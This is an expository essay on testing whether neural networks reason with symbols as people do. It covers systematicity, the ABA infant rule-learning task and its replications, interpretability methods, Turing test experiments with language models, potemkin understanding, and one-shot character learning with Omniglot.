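# How to test whether a neural network reasons with symbols as people do

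## What symbolic reasoning is and what a test must tell apart

Symbolic reasoning means combining symbols according to rules. A symbol is an internal item, in a mind or a machine, that stands for something and can combine with other symbols by rules that ignore its particular content. In algebra, for example, anyone who knows that x + y = y + x can swap the two terms whatever the numbers are. The x in that rule is a variable, a symbol for a role that any value can fill. "The first item on the list" is also a variable, and so is "the person who loves" in a sentence about love.

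Two further properties usually accompany symbols. Compositionality means building complex representations or procedures from parts that keep their function in other combinations. For example, the word "girl" has the same meaning in "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Systematicity means that anyone who can handle one combination of parts can handle the related combinations. English speakers who understand one of those two sentences also understand the other.

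For about forty years cognitive scientists have argued over whether human thought works like this, and whether artificial neural networks can. A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It learns from examples by changing those strengths, without anyone writing in the rules. Networks now give many of the answers that a reasoning person would give, but this does not settle the argument, because the same answer can come from a rule, from a memory of similar cases, or from a shortcut that happens to work on the test at hand. Behavioural tests try to tell these apart using only a system's inputs and outputs, while internal tests examine or alter what happens in between.

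### The classical claim and the connectionist reply

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They defended what they called the classical view, which they defined by two commitments. The first is that a complex representation contains simpler ones, and its meaning depends on what those parts mean and how they fit together. The second is that mental processes respond to that structure. For example, one operation can take anything of the form "P and Q" and produce P, no matter what P and Q are about or how long they are.

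Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that infer A from A&B. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, it writes P. Its token of "A&B" literally contains a token of "A". The connectionist machine has one node labeled "A&B" and another labeled "A", and exciting the first excites the second. The label "A&B" has parts, but the node has no meaningful parts. Swapping the labels would not change how this machine runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the classical machine does. Fodor and Pylyshyn emphasize this difference. A system that contains structured expressions, but whose operation does not depend on their structure, does not meet their definition of a classical system.

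Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument that minds are classical is systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that animals are systematic too, so that an animal able to learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn the reverse. If thoughts consist of reusable parts, one would predict systematicity. If each thought is a separate node, one could engineer a network to have both thoughts in every such pair, but nothing about networks as such explains why minds always have both.

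Connectionists disputed the premise that networks lack structure. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed to numerous attempts to represent structure in neural networks, and concluded that structured representation could not be the main point of disagreement. That reply faces a dilemma, which *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) states and then contests. Either a network merely associates unstructured items and so cannot account for much of cognition, or it processes complex representations and so only implements a classical system, adding nothing at the level of thought. The psychologist Gary Marcus accepted implementation. In *The Algebraic Mind*, he outlined several ways neural systems could be organised to manipulate symbols, and argued that such systems are a better basis for language and cognition than networks that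 do not manipulate symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that a neural network can implement a classical architecture. Such "mere implementation" is disappointing for a psychologist who wanted a new theory of the mind, but it is the interesting possibility for someone who has a trained network and doesn't know how it works. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) observe in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* that Fodor and Pylyshyn do not say how anyone would know that a network had implemented such an architecture. This was hardly an omission in 1988, because the networks that implemented symbol systems had been designed to do so. David Touretzky, for example, had designed one to carry out the operations of the programming language LISP. A network that has learned from examples has no such design, so researchers have to find out whether it implements a symbol system.

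### The ABA task

A small example shows what a test must tell apart. In three-syllable sequences with the pattern ABA, the third syllable repeats the first, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li". Four first syllables (ga, li, ni, ta) and four middle ones (ti, na, gi, la) give sixteen sequences. Suppose three solvers train on all of them except "ta gi ta" and must then supply the third syllable after hearing the first two.

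| Solver | What it has stored | "ga ti …" (trained) | "ta gi …" (held back) | "wo fe …" (new syllables) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | the fifteen sequences | ga | no answer | no answer |
| Links | ga→ga, li→li, ni→ni, ta→ta | ga | ta | no answer |
| Variables | third item = first item | ga | ta | wo |

All three solvers perform identically on familiar items. The lookup solver fails on the held-back sequence, but a solver can pass with just four stored links between particular syllables. Handling a new combination of known parts therefore doesn't show that a solver uses the rule, even though it looks a lot like systematicity. Only syllables that never occurred in training can distinguish the links from the rule. The solver with variables handles these syllables because it binds "first item" to whatever arrives. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) describes variable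 binding as assigning a name to a piece of information, so that rules can refer to the name and leave out the details.

Marcus (2003) makes the same point with binary digits. The training items are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with an identical output, and the test item is 1111. Most people would answer 1111. But every training number ends in 0, so the examples fit "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" equally well. If a network learns what to do with each digit separately, no training example teaches it to write a 1 in the last place. Marcus argues that people, unlike such a network, generalise freely to new cases when they form sentences, and can combine any noun phrase with any verb phrase.

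Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) gave the syllable task to seven-month-old infants. Sixteen infants heard two minutes of synthetic speech in either the ABA or the ABB pattern ("ga ti ti"), with each of sixteen sequences repeated three times. The experimenters then played sequences of entirely new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a loudspeaker behind a flashing light, and measured how long the infants looked toward the light. If the infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar, that would mean they had learned the familiar one. They looked for 9.0 seconds on average when the pattern changed and 6.3 seconds when it stayed the same, and 15 of the 16 looked longer when it changed.

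New syllables can still resemble old ones, though, and the two later experiments controlled for this. In the first experiment, some training sequences and the ABA test items shared the same order of consonants (voiced, unvoiced, voiced), so infants could have learned that order instead of a rule. The second experiment used syllables without this cue, and 15 of 16 infants again looked longer at the changed pattern (7.35 seconds against 5.6). The third compared ABB with AAB. Both patterns contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not distinguish them just by noticing a doubled syllable, yet all 16 looked longer at the changed pattern (8.5 seconds against 6.4). Marcus and colleagues also simulated the task with a simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one word at a time and carries over a trace of what came before. It could not distinguish the two kinds of test sentence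 because it adjusts its connections for each word independently and so learns nothing about words it has not met. The researchers concluded that infants extract rules over variables.

The failure of one kind of network does not show that every network without variables must fail. *Artificial grammer learning by infants* offered a perceptual explanation of the same looking times, without algebraic rules, and reported successful simulations with an auto-associator, a network that learns to reproduce its own input.

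The larger problem is that later studies cast doubt on the infant finding itself. It had looked secure for some time, and *Dog is a dog is a dog* (Saffran, Pollak and colleagues, 2006) extended it to seven-month-olds who saw pictures of dogs and cats instead of hearing syllables. Then Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the syllable study as closely as they could, with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, and found no difference in looking time. They also describe a 2019 meta-analysis by Rabagliati and colleagues of more than 60 related studies, which found an overall effect, but also a great deal of variation and signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, tested 839 infants between five and twelve months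 old across 30 laboratories and found strong evidence for no effect. Analysed separately, 30 of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning.

The three original experiments tested 48 infants in total and the two replications tested 935, so the replications seem to deserve more weight.

On numbers alone, the replications count for more. However, a null result in looking times is ambiguous, since an infant might notice a change and not look longer. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) also warn in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that the methods of infant research have limits that larger samples cannot remove. Even so, the best-known evidence that people bind variables before they can talk is now weak. The logic of the task still holds, because new syllables separate links from rules whether or not babies pass.

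### Whether people reason this way

The infant results are one reason to be careful with the phrase "as people do". Another is the long-standing connectionist view that people learn formal reasoning late, with effort, and largely with the help of marks on paper. In a recent version of this view, *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people are good at spotting patterns and poor at logic, so they write a problem down and break it into steps simple enough to see at a glance. On this view, people can do some of this in their heads with practice, but what they have internalised only approximates the written system.

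The evidence in the essay is mostly about human error. Adults who have just learned something new may agree with the systematic generalisation only 70 to 90% of the time. In an experiment on elementary group theory, people who had worked through examples performed near chance when they judged formal statements about the general case. Professional mathematicians publish flawed proofs. People's mistakes in logic also vary with what the argument is about, and a rule that ignores content would not produce that variation by itself.

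Fodor and Pylyshyn explain people's mistakes by arguing that behaviour depends on limited memory, attention and time as well as on what a person knows. They use the same pencil and paper as evidence for their own view. If supplying them improves performance, they argue, the person already had the knowledge and lacked only the working space to apply it. The dispute is therefore about whether pencil and paper supply the rules or only storage space. Counting errors can't settle it, because both accounts predict errors.

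The essay also draws on artificial intelligence. In 2024 a DeepMind system that reasoned in the formal language Lean, after humans had translated the problems for it, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later a system working in ordinary language reached gold. This is evidence against the idea that symbols must be built in, but much weaker evidence that the system has none. A network trained on ordinary language could have formed variables of its own, and its medal-level performance doesn't show whether it did.

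"Reasons with symbols" and "reasons as people do" are separate claims, and either could be true of a system without the other. A program that completes every ABA sequence correctly is symbolic but, if the connectionists are right, not much like a person. A comparison with people therefore needs scores from people who did the same task under the same conditions, including whether they could write things down. Those scores can be surprisingly low. When Lovering and Pavlick asked 150 online participants to sort synthetic images into 18 classes from three examples of each, the majority answer was correct 63% of the time, while guessing would give 5.6%. Many of the mistakes came from edges that were hard to see, so they are weak evidence about the participants' concepts.

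### How much a pass is worth

One number captures how strongly a pass supports the claim that a system uses symbols. It is the chance that a symbolic system would pass, divided by the chance that a non-symbolic one would:

ratio = P(pass, given symbols) / P(pass, given no symbols)

The odds one should give the claim after the test are the odds one gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. Suppose that symbolic systems pass a test with probability 0.95 and non-symbolic ones with probability 0.90. The ratio is about 1.06, so after a pass, someone who thought the claim 50% likely should move to roughly 51%. If non-symbolic systems instead passed with probability 0.05, the ratio would be 19 and the same person should move to 95%. The increase comes entirely from non-symbolic systems passing less often, since symbolic systems pass at the same rate in both cases.

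Failing a test has a separate likelihood ratio from passing it. On the weak test, a symbolic system fails with probability 0.05 and a non-symbolic one with probability 0.10, so a failure halves the odds that the system is symbolic. A test can therefore give some evidence against symbolic reasoning when a system fails, even if passing gives almost no evidence for it.

Nobody knows these probabilities, and the chance that a non-symbolic system passes is the harder one to estimate because "non-symbolic system" covers so many designs. The best way to estimate it is to build some of these systems and test them, as Marcus and colleagues did with their recurrent network. That network's failure lowered the estimate, and the auto-associator's success raised it again. Two passes with a ratio of 19 each would give a combined ratio of 361 if the tests were independent, but if one shortcut gets a system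 through both, the second pass adds almost no evidence.

### Looking inside a network

Internal tests are meant to raise the ratio by checking how the network produces an answer. They rely on the distinction between weights and activations. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, which are learned in training and stay fixed while the network is in use. The activations are the values of the units as the network processes an input, and they change with every input. If a network holds a rule, the rule must be in its weights, and the current value of a variable must show up in its activations.

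Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of activations for each token's position. Each layer in turn updates these lists. Attention heads, which are components within the layers, move information from one position to another. Given "wo fe", the network must predict the next token from the position of "fe", and an attention head can bring over information from the position of "wo". Attention heads are therefore an obvious place to look for something that works like "first item".

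Ablation means disabling part of a network to see which abilities suffer. If removing a few attention heads ruins the network's completion of ABA sequences but not ABB sequences, those heads matter for ABA. They may not hold a variable, though, because removing four stored links would have the same effect.

Lovering and Pavlick used ablation to test part of the classical definition. Their 18 classes of image each combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge, and they asked whether five image-recognition networks represented these ingredients as separate parts. The networks did well on tests of whether an ingredient could be detected in the activations and whether it could be removed while leaving the others intact. But removing an ingredient should also have stopped the network from correctly naming any class that depended on it, and the networks failed this test. This may mean that their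 answers did not depend on the separate parts in the way the definition requires. However, the method deleted only the most prominent trace of each ingredient, and Lovering and Pavlick thought better tools might change the result.

Activation patching tests a more specific prediction about how the output will change when activations from one run of a network are copied into another. For example, an experimenter runs a network on "ga ti" and on "li na", then repeats the "ga ti" run, replacing the activations thought to hold the first item with those from the "li na" run. If they do hold it, the answer should switch from "ga" to "li". The network is unlikely to produce "li" by accident, because there are thousands of possible tokens. But it could produce "li" using stored links, because the copied activations would trigger the link from li to li. To rule that out, the experimenter has to patch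 in a syllable for which the network could not have learned a link in training, as in the behavioural version of the task.

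## The Turing test and exams written for people

The best-known behavioural test of a machine is older than the argument about symbols. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to pass as the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

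Turing thought that a machine that did well at the imitation game could think, because a conversation can turn to almost any field of human activity and the machine would have to keep up. He treated success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since a thinking machine might give itself away by its style. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. The organisers of one contest relied on that figure in 2014 when they announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the 70% was a forecast, and that the standard Turing set was how often interrogators go wrong when the game is played between a man and a woman.

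### Two experiments with opposite results

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported that interrogators picked a language model as the human in 73% of games. Interrogators exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then said which was the person. Random guessing would select the machine half the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the peer-reviewed version, adds a longer replication.

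The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each played four games as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In the "persona" condition, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this prompt after testing five prompts on seven models. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows a few hand-written rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

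| System | Undergraduates picked it as human | Prolific participants picked it as human | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did reliably better than chance in both groups, but Llama did so only with the Prolific participants. In the replication, 205 new people played 396 games, each lasting a full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

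Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand got a very different result, in which GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by Turing's own standard. They ran the man-and-woman game and the machine game 37 times each, with the interrogator and the contestants in separate rooms and no time limit. Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of its 37 games. They were right in only 16 of the 37 games with the man and the woman, about what guessing would produce.

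Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes. Their machine games took about 14 minutes on average, and only four games ended within five minutes. But interrogators in the replication had fifteen minutes, and both language models still won more than half their games. Llama is the cleanest comparison, because it had the same persona and the same kind of participants in both versions. Its win rate on Prolific fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Within the Canterbury games, too, interrogators who took longer were no more accurate. Time might account for a few points of the roughly seventy-point gap. The choice of benchmark doesn't explain the gap either, since 97% accuracy is higher than both chance and the accuracy in the man-and-woman game.

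The model and its prompt probably matter much more. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and Temtsin and colleagues told it to be a Canterbury student who answered formally in at most two sentences but made frequent grammatical errors. The closest match in San Diego is GPT-4o without a persona, which won 21% of its games. The Canterbury prompt also told the model to wait before answering, as if it were thinking and typing. A language model cannot do this by itself because it only produces text. Jones and Bergen delayed each reply according to its length and the length of the message before it. Unless the Canterbury software also added a delay, the speed of the model's replies could have revealed that it was a machine.

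Smaller differences may also have helped the Canterbury interrogators, who practised with the chat software beforehand and shared a campus with the person they were trying to identify. Undergraduates in San Diego were also harder to fool than Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about local slang or where to get lunch. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Still, GPT-5 won 59% of games of about the same length, which is hard to reconcile with Temtsin and colleagues' suggestion that their result may extend to other language models.

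### What the interrogators were judging

Passing the Turing test is weak evidence that a language model reasons with symbols. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without a persona prompt and 73% with one, using the same weights. If those weights hold rules over variables, they held them in both conditions, so the extra wins came from a change in how the model presented itself.

The interrogators also made small talk in 61% of games and probed opinions, emotions or humour in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They cited style of language most often when explaining their verdicts. In some of the most accurate verdicts, they judged a witness human for not knowing something they thought an AI would know. Ben Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

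Jones and Bergen argue that the models didn't win by tricks alone. A machine can lose for superficial reasons, but to win half its games it must seem more human than half of the real people it meets. They seem right that winning requires the ability to converse, since a system that couldn't follow a chat would presumably lose however much slang it used. But once both witnesses can hold a conversation, a superficial difference is enough to decide between them.

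ELIZA makes the problem worse, because it is the one competitor that certainly uses symbols. If a user types "You don't agree with me", ELIZA can answer "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" It swaps the pronouns and copies whatever words come between them into a template, which is a crude form of variable binding. Yet ELIZA lost about three quarters of its games. So a symbolic system can have a low chance of passing, while the chance for a non-symbolic system is unknown. The second chance could be higher than the first, in which case a pass would be slight evidence against symbols.

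### A machine that looks up its replies

Better judges might fix some of these problems, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of good conversation guarantees intelligence. He notes that human judges may reject a thinking machine because its style is mechanical, or accept a mindless one because they are gullible. (The secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's inventor, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately.) Block therefore drops the judge and considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, including ones nobody actually makes.

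Block's counterexample is a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation of a given length. It only looks up the conversation so far in a table and prints the stored reply. Its replies are as good as those of the intelligent people who filled in the table, but the machine is not intelligent. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. In a text for edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he similarly argues that the same movements could be different actions, such as a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause.

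Block's argument still allows for intelligence that works differently from ours. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and write scientific papers as people do but whose minds work differently. One species might draw inferences directly from sentences of its language, while the other might first translate them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent. Both species resemble the variables solver from the ABA task, though they process information differently, and Block's machine is an enormous version of the lookup solver.

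How enormous is easy to estimate. The table fixes the machine's own replies, so it needs one entry for each sequence of messages that the interrogator might send. If there are M possible messages at each turn and the interrogator gets n turns, then

entries = M + M² + … + Mⁿ ≈ Mⁿ

Suppose that every message is ten words long and that only ten choices make sense at each word, which is probably too few. Then M is 10¹⁰. Four turns, half of an eight-message conversation, need about 10⁴⁰ entries. The median conversation in the fifteen-minute games had 22 messages, and half of that, eleven turns, needs about 10¹¹⁰. For comparison, the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms and the observable universe roughly 10⁸⁰.

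These figures leave out interrogators who type nonsense, and in Jones and Bergen's experiment those who hit random keys or wrote strange things were among the most accurate. Messages in that experiment could run to 300 characters. With 95 characters on a keyboard, there are about 10⁵⁹³ possible messages of that length, so a table covering only the first message would not fit in the universe. A programmer could save space by giving one stock reply to all nonsense, but the machine would then have to sort messages into kinds, which is more than pure lookup.

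In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro argues that the size of the lookup table defeats Block's objection, since any machine that people could build and that passed a rigorous enough Turing test would have to do something more interesting than lookup. An earlier version of the essay described the table as larger than the observable universe. On the assumptions above, that is true for a fifteen-minute conversation but not for a short one, though nobody could build the smaller table either.

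Block and Gilestro are mostly answering different questions. Block was attacking a definition, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. If the question is what a pass is evidence for, Block's table doesn't weaken the test, because the table is impossible to build and the chance that an interrogator is talking to it is zero. Every non-symbolic system that someone could build does weaken the test, and such a system needs replies only for the kinds of conversation that interrogators tend to start. ELIZA, for example, won 27% of its games on Prolific with a few simple tricks.

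Gilestro extends the argument to language models by comparing their size with the size of their training text. A version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text came to somewhere between 4 and 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times more. The model cannot have stored all of that text, so it must have found a more compact way to reproduce its structure. Gilestro qualifies this by noting that models do memorise particular passages and exam questions, and that the program gzip compresses text without understanding any of it.

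The ABA task suggests a further limit. The links solver's four links also reproduce the training data compactly, so compression rules out the lookup solver but not the links solver or the variables solver. Finding out which of these two a network has learned requires examining its mechanism, because trained networks can reach the same accuracy by different mechanisms.

### Exams written for people

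Exams have an advantage over conversation in that the examiner chooses the questions. When GPT-4 took the American bar exam, it had to answer questions about law, and a charming manner was not enough to pass. But an exam covers only a tiny part of its subject. Examiners also rely on an assumption about the people who take it, which Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

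People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a question or two to find the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. They call a small set of questions S a keystone if

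for every f in F_h: if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept, because no human misunderstanding produces all of those answers. A language model, however, may interpret the concept in a way no person would, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. An exam written for people is therefore valid for a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are ones that people might also have.

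Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked for a definition of each concept, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined, and measured the share of wrong answers, which they called the "potemkin rate". It was 0.40 both when the models had to write an example that met given requirements and when they had to edit one. The rate was 0.55 when they had to say whether something was an example, but that figure is scaled so that guessing scores 1. It means the models got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong, compared with the half they would get wrong by guessing.

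One of the examples resembles the ABA task. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that it didn't. If one internal rule had produced the explanation, the poem and the judgement, they should have agreed. They could disagree if the model had separate associations for explaining rhyme schemes and for writing verse.

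To measure how common such conflicts are, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it to classify what it had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the level expected from guessing, the average score was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64, and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03.

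A second automated test gave worse results. Each model wrote new questions related to exam questions it had answered correctly, answered them, and then marked the answers. One model correctly wrote that two people were third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, then marked that answer wrong. The average score was 0.62 on the same scale, and o3-mini did slightly worse, at 0.66. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because it misses cases where a model marks its own wrong answer as correct. That holds only if every error comes from a misunderstanding, and a model can miscount generations without misunderstanding what cousins are, as people do.

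The larger gap in the evidence is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. They judged from examples that nobody who understood the concepts would fail in these ways. That is easy to believe for the ABAB poem, but less obvious for game theory or for deciding whether a forum post shows a particular bias. The group theory experiment found a similar split in people between working through examples and judging general statements. A failure to use a concept also doesn't always mean that the concept is missing. Tokens don't directly show how a word sounds, so some of the rhyming mistakes may resemble those Lovering and Pavlick's participants made about hard-to-see edges.

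An exam could ask for more than a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this by counting a model as having passed only if it had also classified several examples correctly. Its chance of getting ten further examples right was only modestly higher than when a definition was enough to pass. The exact rates will have changed with newer models, but a high score on a human exam is still evidence that a model understands the subject only to the extent that someone has checked what else the model gets wrong.

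### Whether talk of mimicry can be refuted

Skepticism about test results can go too far, treating every success as imitation and every failure as proof that the ability is missing. Gilestro recounts that when GPT-4 did well on the bar exam, several prominent critics accepted the score but denied that it was evidence of legal reasoning. He calls this pattern the mimicry trap. A critic who is already convinced that some kind of being cannot have an ability reclassifies what would normally count as evidence of it as imitation. His oldest case is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose poems were so accomplished that in 1772 eighteen prominent citizens examined her to establish whether she had written them, and confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson later denied that she was a poet, and Gilestro asks what poem could have changed Jefferson's mind.

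He proposes that anyone who calls a system's performance mimicry should say, before the evidence comes in, what result would make them withdraw the claim. The result must be measurable, and it must also count as evidence in a person or an animal.

This demand seems fair, and some of the sceptical work above meets it better than the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues name a measurable result: a model that used concepts as well as it defined them would have a potemkin rate near zero. They do less well on consistency, because they never measured the rate for people. Critics who say that a network only imitates symbolic reasoning could also meet the demand by agreeing in advance on what would make them give up the claim. They could require that the network complete ABA sequences with syllables that were not in its training data, and that its answer change as predicted when an experimenter patches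 in a new first syllable.

Gilestro distrusts wholesale objections to a system's mechanism, but he wants mechanism to count openly, together with behaviour, as evidence for or against intelligence. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, including new ones. A network could have that capacity without any variables, so someone who accepts his whole account of intelligence still has to find out whether the network reasons with symbols.

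His strongest comparison is with animals. Researchers cannot interview crows and bees, so they judge them by what they do, and for a long time they dismissed impressive behaviour as instinct. In one experiment Gilestro describes, bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a reward of sugar water. When the observers' turn came, they rolled whichever ball was closest, although they had seen a more distant one moved. This is evidence that the bees had learned something about the goal, because the experimenters had arranged the test so that simple copying would have led them to the distant ball. Marcus and colleagues also separated two competing explanations when they removed the consonant cue from the syllables in their infant experiment.

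*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract that has not yet been peer-reviewed, recommends testing AI systems with the methods that scientists have developed for infants, animals and patients with brain injuries. It also claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If so, Mancoridis and colleagues' assumption does not hold for these models, and a control that works for infants may miss the shortcuts that a network uses.

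Controls of this kind depend on knowing what the subject has already encountered. Marcus and colleagues chose the syllables, so they could be sure that no infant had learned "wo fe wo" during the experiment. Nobody can be as sure that a model trained on much of the internet has not seen a bar exam question, and an open conversation has no such control. Like Turing's test, the "visual Turing test" uses judges, who try to tell a program's drawings from people's, but it lets the experimenter choose characters that the program has not seen.

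## Learning a handwritten character from one example

People who see an unfamiliar letter once can usually recognise it in someone else's handwriting, copy it, and say roughly which strokes make it up. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) compared people with machines on abilities like these. Its dataset, Omniglot, contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Some of the alphabets belong to real languages such as Hebrew and Korean, and others come from television programmes and video games. Twenty people copied each character on a web page with a mouse, and the page recorded the path they drew as well as the finished image.

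Omniglot comes with five tasks. The classification task is to find a new character among twenty after seeing one drawing of it. The parsing task is to work out which strokes produced a drawing, and in what order. The other three are to draw new examples of a character after seeing it once, to invent characters that fit an alphabet after seeing ten of its letters, and to invent characters with no alphabet to match.

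Learning from one example seemed to require concepts made of parts. A more complicated statistical model normally needs more data, yet people form a detailed concept of a letter from very little. Lake and colleagues proposed that people build new concepts from parts they already have. A learner who knows the common pen movements and the ways of joining them can tell from one drawing which movements make up a new letter and how they fit together. A learner who starts from pixels would need many drawings to learn which differences matter. This argument depends on the assumption that a learner without parts has to start from pixels.

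### A program for each character

Lake and colleagues built a model called Bayesian Program Learning, or BPL, which represents each character as a small program for drawing it. BPL invents a character in three steps:

1. It chooses the number of strokes. A stroke is everything the pen draws between touching the paper and lifting off.
2. It builds each stroke from simple movements, picked from a library of 1,250. Each pick depends on the one before, so common sequences such as right angles turn up often.
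3. It chooses where each stroke begins, which can be at a position of its own, at the start or end of an earlier stroke, or partway along one.

BPL makes these choices at random, with probabilities learned from 30 of the alphabets. Lake and colleagues kept the other 20 for testing. They made the library by sorting about 55,000 recorded pen movements into groups of similar shape and size.

The resulting program describes the character in general. Each time BPL runs the program it adds motor noise, the small variations of a human hand, by bending the curves slightly and shifting the starting points. It then resizes and moves the whole drawing and turns the pen's path into ink. The probability of a particular result is the product of three terms:

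P(program, pen path, image) = P(program) × P(pen path | program) × P(image | pen path)

These programs contain variables. "Begin at the end of stroke 1" works whatever shape stroke 1 has, just as "third item = first item" works for any syllable. Parab describes a similar model from 2017 that writes patterns such as ABA as small programs with variables. BPL's designers built symbols into it, so it doesn't need to be tested for them.

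To learn a character from an image, BPL looks for a program that could have produced it. It thins the lines to a width of one pixel, marks the ends and junctions, and traces this skeleton many times along random routes. At a junction it is most likely to go straight on. It penalises lifting the pen as much as a 45-degree turn, and going back over a line as much as a 90-degree turn. This gives up to 150 candidate programs for drawing the character. BPL scores each one by how probable it is and how well it reproduces the image, then adjusts the best ones to improve the fit.

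For classification, BPL keeps the five best programs for each example. It varies the motor noise to fit them to the new drawing as closely as possible, and computes

score = log P(new drawing | example)

If the two images show different characters, turning one into the other would take an improbable amount of noise, so the score is low. BPL also compares them in the opposite direction, from the new drawing to the example, and chooses the character with the best combined score.

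### Finding the same character among twenty

All twenty characters on each trial came from the same alphabet, and a different person had drawn the character to be matched. Forty people did ten trials each. Lake and colleagues compared their results with those of BPL and several other systems, including two convolutional networks, the usual kind of network for recognising images. They trained one to name the 964 characters in the 30 background alphabets. The other, a "Siamese" network from a separate study that Salakhutdinov also worked on, was trained to judge whether two images showed the same character.

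| Solver | Errors |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 95% |
| Direct comparison of the two images | 38.8% |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% |
| People | 4.5% |
| BPL without learned movements or relations | 3.5% |
| BPL | 3.3% |

On 400 trials, these rates come to 18 mistakes for people and 13 for BPL, so the two did about equally well. People could probably have done better, since they answered quickly and earned nothing extra for correct answers.

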